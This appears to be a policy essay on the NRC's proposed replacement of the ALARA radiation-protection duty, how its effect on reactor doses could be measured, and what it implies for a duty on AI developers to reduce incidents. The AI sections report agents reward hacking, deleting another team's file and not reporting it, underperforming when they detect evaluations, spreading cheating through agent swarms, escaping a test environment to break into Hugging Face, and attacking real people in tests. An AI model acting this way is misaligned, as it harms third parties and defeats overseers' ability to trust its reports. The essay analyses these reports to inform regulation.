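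These figures are hard to reconcile with the NRC's statement that its limits are well below levels associated with known health effects. The statement is true of direct tissue damage. For cancer, however, the ICRP, in a passage the NRC quotes, treats studies of atomic bomb survivors as informative down to about 10 rem, which a worker at the limit of 5 rem a year would reach in two years. The survivors received their dose almost instantly, and the same dose spread over years may do less harm. But the NRC, in its own reading of the science, does not treat 5 rem a year as free of risk.

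The NRC replies that the limits still provide adequate protection because they hold the risk to a level it considers acceptable for radiation work. It also expects the remaining requirements and industry practice to control doses below the limits. The agency wrote that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits because of efforts "generally founded on ALARA practices". It called this result a net benefit, but added that some of the efforts were probably too cautious. This account helps the NRC's critics, because if ALARA produced the low doses, the agency needs a reason to think they will last without it.

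The promised savings are also in tension with the promised stability. A plant that changes nothing will save only some paperwork, and dropping protective measures to save money will usually raise doses. The NRC can reasonably answer that the extra dose would be small and not worth the cost of avoiding it, but that is different from saying that protection will stay the same.

At the NRC's own dollar value for radiation dose, roughly 1,400 person-rem of extra dose a year would cancel the estimated annual savings of $10.5 million for industry and regulators together. If reactor workers received all of that dose, the average would rise from 53 to about 68 person-rem per reactor, slightly above its range since 2016. Many of the savings are unrelated to reactor workers' doses, so the break-even dose for removing ALARA alone is probably lower, unless the benefits that the NRC left out are substantial.

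The Environmental Protection Network, a group that draws on more than 800 former staff and appointees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called the changes "deeply flawed" in its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) and said the NRC should redo or abandon them. The group also disputed that the rule would help the nuclear industry.

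### What the industry wants

According to Kriha and colleagues, companies' main complaint about ALARA is that "reasonable" is subjective and that regulators have imposed requirements without a good safety case. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that the proposal could meaningfully reduce costs for utilities and other licensees. Pillsbury and Kriha and colleagues' firm both advise companies that the NRC regulates, so their summaries are better evidence of the industry's hopes than of its actual savings.

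Support is less uniform among groups that favour nuclear power. McGuire reported that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in its comment on the proposal, backed keeping the LNT model but had concerns about other parts. The group had argued earlier in 2026 that reform must preserve the country's reputation for nuclear safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* called the review of ALARA a legitimate opportunity to modernise, but said the work needed coordination across federal law. For example, the NRC would raise its constraint on the public dose due to airborne releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year, and the EPA would have to decide whether that still leaves the ample margin of safety that the Clean Air Act requires.

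Nieh expects no major changes at existing large reactors and sees the main benefit in faster work on new, smaller ones. The NRC has designed the rule so that any program that complies with ALARA also complies with the replacement, so an owner could keep its ALARA committee, dose goals and spending values unchanged. Some owners may have to keep them, at least for a while, because their licences or procedures contain commitments that refer to ALARA. Kriha and colleagues advise licensees to check for these commitments.

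### What each view predicts

Repeal would remove the legal duty but leave most other influences on dose in place, because existing plants may continue as before. Owners would still lose money during outages, and INPO could still compare plants by dose. Repeal would therefore be a better test of what keeps doses down than anything in the earlier record, where the duty and the other influences always operated together.

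| If this mainly holds doses down | Doses at existing reactors after repeal should |
|---|---|
| Profit from shorter outages and pressure from INPO | Stay close to the recent average of 56 person-rem per reactor |
| The legal duty | Rise gradually, first on jobs where protection costs money and saves no outage time |
| Excessive caution, as the NRC argues | Rise slightly, then level off, while spending on protection falls |
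| Low-cobalt parts and other past investments | Stay flat for years, then rise if owners neglect replacements and cleaning |

The second and third predictions differ mostly in how far doses rise. If owners switched from their own values to the NRC's, a measure costing $12,000 per person-rem avoided would no longer be worth its cost. The median value in the 2017 survey of power companies was about $13,500, so many owners could drop such measures. Doses would stop rising once owners had dropped every measure that cost more than the NRC's value. Doses would rise further if the legal duty had also been limiting them in other ways, for example by giving radiation protection managers the authority to delay a job.

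Flat doses after the ALARA duty is removed would show that plants can hold doses down without it for a time, but not that they would have reached the same level without it. Staff trained under ALARA will still run these programs for years. A rise in doses would also need careful interpretation, because ageing equipment and power increases could add dose under any rule.

Industrial radiography would be a separate test of the effect of repeal. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul* told members that the proposal also changes the rules for radiographers. The proposal would delete the list of duties for each firm's radiation safety officer and leave those duties to guidance. Radiographers' average dose barely fell under ALARA, so repeal might make little difference. If their doses rose after repeal, the ALARA duty had probably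 been preventing an increase.

### Which records would show a drift

Collective dose per reactor is the best overall measure, if analysts average it over four years to remove the effect of the refuelling cycle. The natural baseline is the average for 2021–24, the last four years before the executive order. Later years are less suitable because owners may have begun to relax dose controls, expecting the rule.

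The number of workers receiving 1 rem or more could give an earlier warning, because it would rise if plants stopped paying for shielding on the most radioactive jobs or stopped sharing those jobs among more people. But this count was already rising before the proposal, so a further increase would not by itself indicate that repeal was the cause.

Other parts of the proposal could make dose records harder to interpret. According to Kriha and colleagues, licensees could note that a worker received a small dose without recording the number, if the dose was no more than 10 percent of the applicable monitoring criteria. If those criteria are the 0.5 rem trigger, doses up to 0.05 rem could be left out of the totals. Nearly two-thirds of exposed reactor workers are below 0.1 rem, so the average measurable dose might change a great deal just because of how doses are recorded. The change would not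 affect counts at 1 rem and above.

Licensees could also choose newer methods of calculating dose without asking the NRC first, which matters most at fuel plants because of the newer dose factors for uranium. An unplanned dose above 5 rem would need a report only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 25 rem, so the number of such reports could fall without any improvement in protection.

Comparing American doses with those in countries that keep ALARA would help separate the effect of repeal from the effects of ageing and other trends. PWRs outside the United States and France are a promising comparison group because their average dose is close to that of American PWRs. If American doses rose while theirs stayed level, repeal would be a likely cause. The comparison would be slow, though, because ISOE's detailed reports appear about three years late.

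The states that license most radiography firms currently have some freedom in how they word the ALARA duty. The NRC would reclassify the new version as a basic standard that states should copy almost exactly, which would leave researchers fewer differences between states to compare. State regulators may need to revise their own rules (National Law Review, 2026), and some will probably do so later than others. Researchers could use those delays to compare similar firms under the old and new rules. They would have to collect the doses from the states, since these firms do not report to the NRC.

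### When a verdict could come

The NRC's dose figures for 2024 did not appear until March 2026. If the final rule takes effect in March 2027, the first full year without ALARA will be 2028, and its figures will appear around March 2030 if the delay is the same. Many BWRs refuel every two years, so a fair first assessment would also require the 2029 figures, which would appear in 2031. A four-year average for 2028–31 would be available in about 2033.

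A larger change would be easier to detect by then. If doses rose by 5 percent a year from 2027, the 2028–31 average would be about 63 person-rem per reactor, well above the baseline of 56. If they rose by 1 percent a year, the average would be about 57, which is within ordinary variation, and the NRC's yearly significance test would probably not detect the rise either.

The Department of Energy publishes doses for its workers and dropped ALARA earlier, so its records could provide evidence sooner. But much of its work is cleanup and weapons production, so a change there might not carry over to power reactors.

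Any effect of repeal will take longest to appear at new reactors. Designers decide on shielding, materials and access to equipment years before anyone works in the plant, and these choices are expensive to reverse. If repeal leads designers to accept higher dose rates, the effect will not appear in dose records until the reactors have run long enough for deposits to build up and for crews to begin major maintenance, probably well into the 2030s.

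## What the record implies for duties on AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly manage severe risks with thresholds, much as reactor owners would manage doses if the dose limit were their only rule. A developer's safety framework names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will put in place before releasing a model that has them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A 2025 template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains typical wording. One tier covers models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own, and the developer treats that risk as unacceptable until it has adequate safety and security measures. Such a tier doesn't require the developer to keep reducing the risk once those measures are in place.

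### How far current rules require continued reduction

The EU's AI Act comes closer to ALARA. Its Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in products. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

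Taken alone, "technically feasible" is stricter than ALARA because it makes no allowance for cost. But the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" in choosing measures. ALARA requires reducing a risk that is already acceptable if the reduction is reasonable, but it is unclear whether the article requires this of providers.

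In its draft AI Act, the European Commission proposed reducing risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that this would make the level of risk society bears depend on a vaguely defined "state of the art". It suggested the British version of ALARA, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as a compromise between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". The Act's final text is closer to the Parliament's version.

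Article 9 does not apply yet, so nobody can observe what it achieves. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. They took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards providers are meant to follow, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

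General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. Their developers can choose to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other working-group chairs drew up. Under its safety chapter, a developer defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must decide in advance.

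The Code also contains something like a duty to reduce risk. Developers must assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, and will often have to adopt at least the state of the art in safety measures, so protection should improve as methods do. But the stated aim is to keep risks acceptable, and a developer that matches its competitors' methods could meet the state-of-the-art requirement without making a cheap improvement that is available to it.

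The United States has no comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at six firms. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the Accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". These accounts describe ways to control and check risk but no duty to keep reducing it.

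American negligence law already requires reasonable care, which resembles ALARA in weighing precautions against harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI companies may already be in breach, because they do not appear to follow parts of the government's voluntary risk management framework. But courts usually apply the negligence standard only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so it produces no yearly record of whether risk is falling.

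Some researchers want to apply the nuclear principle to AI more directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) refers to both ALARA and ALARP. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes ALARP for safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer justifies releasing a model. Under ALARP, a developer could accept a remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This favours safety more than the NRC's cost test, which lets a plant reject a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit.

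### What could take the place of dose

ALARA works with a quantity that a device can measure for each worker. Individual doses add up to a total, and an accepted model ties that total to expected harm. Three published or required AI measures have some of these properties:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Does it add up? | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dose | Dosimeters | Yes | Proportional, under the LNT model |
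| Cheating rate | Repeated tests on set tasks | Only when combined with the amount of use | Unknown |
| User-reported incidents | Posts that users choose to write | Only with agreed weights for severity | Direct, but unverified |
| Serious incidents | Developers' reports to a regulator | Yes, within each type of harm | Direct, but the cause may be disputed |

The cheating rate is the share of test runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes a shortcut that satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, gives this rate for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte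 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. Large gaps like this are informative, but small ones may not be. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, cheated in 1.1 percent of runs. Even with 1,000 runs for each model, that would be 11 cheating runs against Astra's 8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

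A test rate is also a poor guide to total harm without figures on use. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. If 90 percent of Google's agent tasks went to Flash and the rest to Neon, the weighted average cheating rate would be 57 percent, but with the shares reversed it would be 13 percent. Real tasks may also offer fewer chances to cheat than the test scenarios, and the damage from each cheat may range from none to a great deal.

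Cheating by one agent can also lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In contrast, one worker's radiation dose does not raise a colleague's. Cheating incidents can still be added up afterwards, but preventing an early one may avert several more. Tests of agents working alone will miss this effect.

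Counts of incidents in real use are closer to actual harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports that users posted online. A language model sorted them and rated 1,468 as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe, with the rest unrated. The reports are unverified, and the site doesn't give the number of tasks agents completed, so a rise in reports could come from more use, more complaints or worse models.

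Adding up these incidents requires a judgement about severity. If a minor incident counts as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the severe incidents account for 62 percent of the total harm. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, they account for 27 percent. The LNT model supplies such weights for radiation, but AI has no accepted equivalent.

Under the Code, developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports would cover much graver harm, but the Code does not require developers to publish them. It also lets a developer combine several similar incidents in one report, so there could be fewer reports than incidents. Deciding whether the model led to the harm "directly or indirectly" is also harder than reading a dosimeter.

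### Models that recognise tests, and measures that become targets

A dosimeter gives the same reading whether or not an inspector will see it, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. The Code lists detecting an evaluation and underperforming as a form of deception. A model that cheated only when it predicted that nobody would check would have an excellent test score. Developers can guard against this by comparing test results with an audited sample of real use. If the model cheats much more often in the sample, its rate of cheating in tests should not count as evidence of improvement.

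Even without deception, estimates of cheating vary widely. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts, while earlier audits had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts and 0.3 percent of all logs. The audits covered different models, which explains some of the gap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into tasks so that software can detect when a model uses them.

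Measures can also lose their value once developers have a reason to improve their scores. A developer could train a model on tasks similar to the test, just as reactor managers can lower the count of high doses by rotating workers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make such training harder. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws that let agents score well without doing the intended task, and NIST, the US standards agency, has warned evaluators about such loopholes.

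In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. A measure that counted only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

For AI developers, the best available substitute for dose is probably the number of incidents in real use, separated by severity and reported both per task and in total. Test results can give an earlier warning. Developers need to define a task carefully because agents are taking on longer jobs. If a typical task grows from ten minutes of work to a day, incidents per task could rise even while incidents per hour of work fall. Nuclear industry analysts face a similar problem, so they look at dose per unit of electricity as well as dose per reactor.

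### Where the comparison with radiation breaks down

Dose records track routine harm but do not measure the risk of rare catastrophes. The average dose at US reactors fell by 13 percent in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI developer could likewise report fewer incidents every year until one of its models helped someone cause a disaster.

Nuclear regulation has separate rules for accidents, and AI regulation can likewise keep capability thresholds alongside a reduction duty. Routine AI incidents may also be more informative about catastrophe than routine radiation doses are. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that low-stakes cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. An August 2026 Anthropic study supports this by finding that models that had learned to cheat in training went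 on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But nobody can yet convert a cheating rate into a probability of disaster.

A cost test is also much less useful for catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. Any reduction in that chance would then justify any cost. Assigning a finite value still leaves the problem of estimating how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth $10 trillion, which makes the safeguard worth $100 million a year. If the estimated reduction could be ten times too high or too low, the value could be anywhere from $10 million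 to $1 billion, and the test will often fail to settle whether to buy the safeguard.

AI models also change faster than reactors. American reactors run for decades, and it took four-year averages to establish that their doses had levelled off. Gray Swan lists five new models from two developers dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, so a four-year average would cover many generations of models. And while a pipe free of cobalt stays cleaner for years, an improvement in one model can be lost as soon as the next is released.

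A duty to reduce incidents should apply to a developer's whole output rather than to each model. Large AI developers collect data much faster than reactor operators do. If a developer had 1,000 independent incidents in one quarter and 900 in the next, over the same number of tasks, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The figures would be less reliable if one flaw affected many users at once, just as one difficult outage makes a reactor's dose figures less reliable.

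The most important difference between radiation and AI may be who suffers the harm. When reactor workers receive doses, their employer pays for replacement staff and longer outages. But much of the harm from AI falls on people with no connection to the developer. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. InternetUA reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

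AI developers have some commercial reason to prevent incidents, since customers may leave if an agent deletes their files. That reason is weaker when the agent harms a third party. Radiographers' average dose barely fell under ALARA, and precautions in radiography rarely save the employer money. A similar duty on AI developers may therefore achieve little unless liability, fines or public comparison give them a stronger reason to prevent harm to third parties.

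### Design lessons from the dose records

A rule for AI needs both a limit and a duty to go below it. The limit on each worker's dose did not stop reactors' collective dose from rising after 1978, because plants exposed more workers. Under a limit on incidents per task, total AI incidents could still rise in the same way as use grows. In radiography, doses stayed almost flat for decades despite a duty to reduce them, and in such cases a limit at least caps the risk.

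AI developers should be required to report safety data, and the data should be public. The NRC receives data from every operating reactor, whereas the voluntary ISOE network has large gaps in its North American data. Because the NRC publishes its figures, outsiders can check the dose data behind the agency's claim that ALARA is working. InternetUA notes that most public safety data on AI models come from the developers' own evaluations.

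Definitions need to stay stable, or at least overlap when they change. A change of definition explains most of the 1994 jump in fuel plants' recorded dose. Regulators would also need to merge duplicate records, as the NRC does for transient workers. If ten companies use the same model and each reports a similar incident, the reports look minor separately but may reveal a serious flaw together.

Comparing firms seems to work better when someone follows up on the results, as INPO did with reactor owners. Radiographers' doses did not fall after the NRC ranked their firms without following up. Gray Swan's tracker already ranks AI developers, and the reactor record suggests that those near the bottom should also have to explain their position.

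The evidence that sharing methods lowers dose is only correlational, partly because ISOE does not track which plants adopt which methods. An AI scheme could avoid that gap by requiring developers to report which shared safeguards they use and when they adopted them. Sharing may be harder for AI developers, who compete directly, than it was for the electric utilities of the 1980s, many of which had local monopolies. A regulator could require developers to disclose safeguards that prevent severe incidents while letting them keep other methods secret.

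Power companies' own values for avoided dose vary widely, so AI regulators should also publish the monetary value they place on avoiding an incident. They should update it more promptly than the NRC did. For deaths, they could start from the $12.6 million that the NRC uses for a statistical life. Lost data, fraud and damaged computer systems would need separate values, perhaps based on repair costs.

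Reducing a hazard at its source can achieve more than supervising it, as Quad Cities found when it reduced the cobalt in its pipes. Kouremetis's anti-cheating instructions are comparable to supervision, and eight of the 22 models still completed some tasks by cheating under the strictest ones. The wide range in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can do more by changing how they train models, although the scores do not show which changes worked.

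Finally, if a developer's figures level off, that should lead to a review of the measures it has rejected. As with reactor doses, flat figures alone are not enough to tell whether reasonable options remain.

### A specimen duty and a worked example

These lessons could fit into a short rule:

1. A developer must keep the number of incidents per million tasks below the regulator's limits, which cover all incidents and severe incidents separately.
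2. Below those limits, it must adopt any available measure that costs less than the harm it would prevent, using the value per incident that the regulator publishes and updates each year.
3. Each quarter, it must publish its number of tasks and its incidents at each level of severity, based on an audited sample of real use. If it changes a definition, it must report under both versions for a year.
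4. If either the rate or the total has not fallen over a year, it must publish the measures it rejected, with their costs and expected effects, and an outside auditor must check them.
5. Compliance does not exempt a model from any capability threshold, and a developer may not use it as evidence that a model poses no catastrophic risk.

Suppose this duty takes effect at the start of a developer's second year. The limit for all incidents is 60 per million tasks, and the regulator values avoiding an incident at $2,500. During that year, a better model halves the incident rate, but use triples. The developer considers two further safeguards. A new permission system would prevent 20 percent of incidents and cost $6 million a year, regardless of how many tasks agents complete. A second model that checks every task would prevent 40 percent of incidents and cost 4 cents per task.

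| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 million | 600 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 50 | 25 |
| Total incidents | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Benefit of the permission system | $5.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Cost of the permission system | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Benefit of the checking model, per task | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Cost of the checking model, per task | 4 cents | 4 cents |

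*Each safeguard considered separately*

Under the limit alone, the developer would have nothing to do, although total incidents rose by half. Under the reduction duty, it must install the permission system in year 2. It does not have to use the checking model, even though that would have been worth its cost in year 1. In general, a safeguard with a fixed yearly cost C is worth adopting if

f × p × N × V > C

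where f is the share of incidents it prevents, p is the incident rate per task, N is the number of tasks and V is the value of avoiding an incident. For a safeguard that costs c per task, the number of tasks cancels out and the test becomes f × p × V > c. Growth in use therefore strengthens the case for fixed-cost safeguards but not for those that cost money on every task.

The permission system lowers the total to 12,000 incidents, or 20 per million tasks. That is still 20 percent more than in year 1, so the developer must publish its reasons for rejecting the checking model. At 600 million tasks, the checking model would cost $24 million and prevent 4,800 of the remaining incidents, or $5,000 each. This is twice the regulator's value, so the rejection is justified if the auditor confirms the figures. If the checking model's cost later drops below 2 cents per task, the developer will have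 to adopt the model.

The developer has complied fully while causing more total harm than before. This may be acceptable, since its users also get three times as much work done. A government that wanted total harm to fall would have to raise the value per incident or cap the total directly.

Accounting for severity could change the result. Suppose 100 of the incidents in year 1 were severe, and the better model reduced only the minor ones. With three times the use, severe incidents would triple to 300, even though the overall rate had halved. The permission system would reduce them to 240, and the checking model would prevent another 96. If the regulator valued avoiding a severe incident at $300,000, those 96 alone would be worth $28.8 million, more than the $24 million cost, and the developer would have to use the checking model. Using one average value for all incidents would hide this,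 just as an average dose can hide changes among the most exposed workers.

### The case against such a duty

Critics could call the duty vague, which is the complaint behind the NRC chairman's speed-limit comparison. Publishing a value per incident addresses much of this complaint, because the developer and the auditor can then do the same calculation. Someone still has to judge how many incidents a safeguard would prevent, and a developer that wants to avoid a cost has a reason to estimate low. Comparing past estimates with results would help expose this bias.

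Cost is a second objection. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. A reduction duty would add record-keeping and audits. The cost test means developers need not buy safeguards that cost more than they are worth, but it does not cover paperwork, which could be a heavy burden for small firms. Exempting developers below a certain number of tasks would reduce that burden, but a small developer can still cause a severe incident and should have to report it.

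The record also gives reason to doubt that enforcement would be effective. Making ALARA binding did not speed up the fall in reactor doses, and Fermi 2 received no violation for its large overrun in 2014. A duty on AI developers could also become a formality, particularly if they know far more about their models than the regulator does. The specimen duty gives an auditor something more definite to check than whether an effort was reasonable, and a regulator could fine a developer for omitting a cheap safeguard from its list. But better wording will not help much if the regulator lacks skilled staff or access to the developer's data.

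Good numbers could also create false confidence. The NRC still cites its dose record as a success, years after doses stopped falling. The danger is greater in AI, because a falling incident rate might persuade a government to relax its rules on catastrophic risks that the rate does not measure. Developers might also move safety staff from those risks to the incidents that regulators count. The fifth clause of the specimen duty prevents a developer from using its incident rate as formal evidence of safety, but it cannot stop politicians or the public from seeing it that way. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing capability test results next to the incident figures, and by requiring developers to report how many staff work on each kind of risk.
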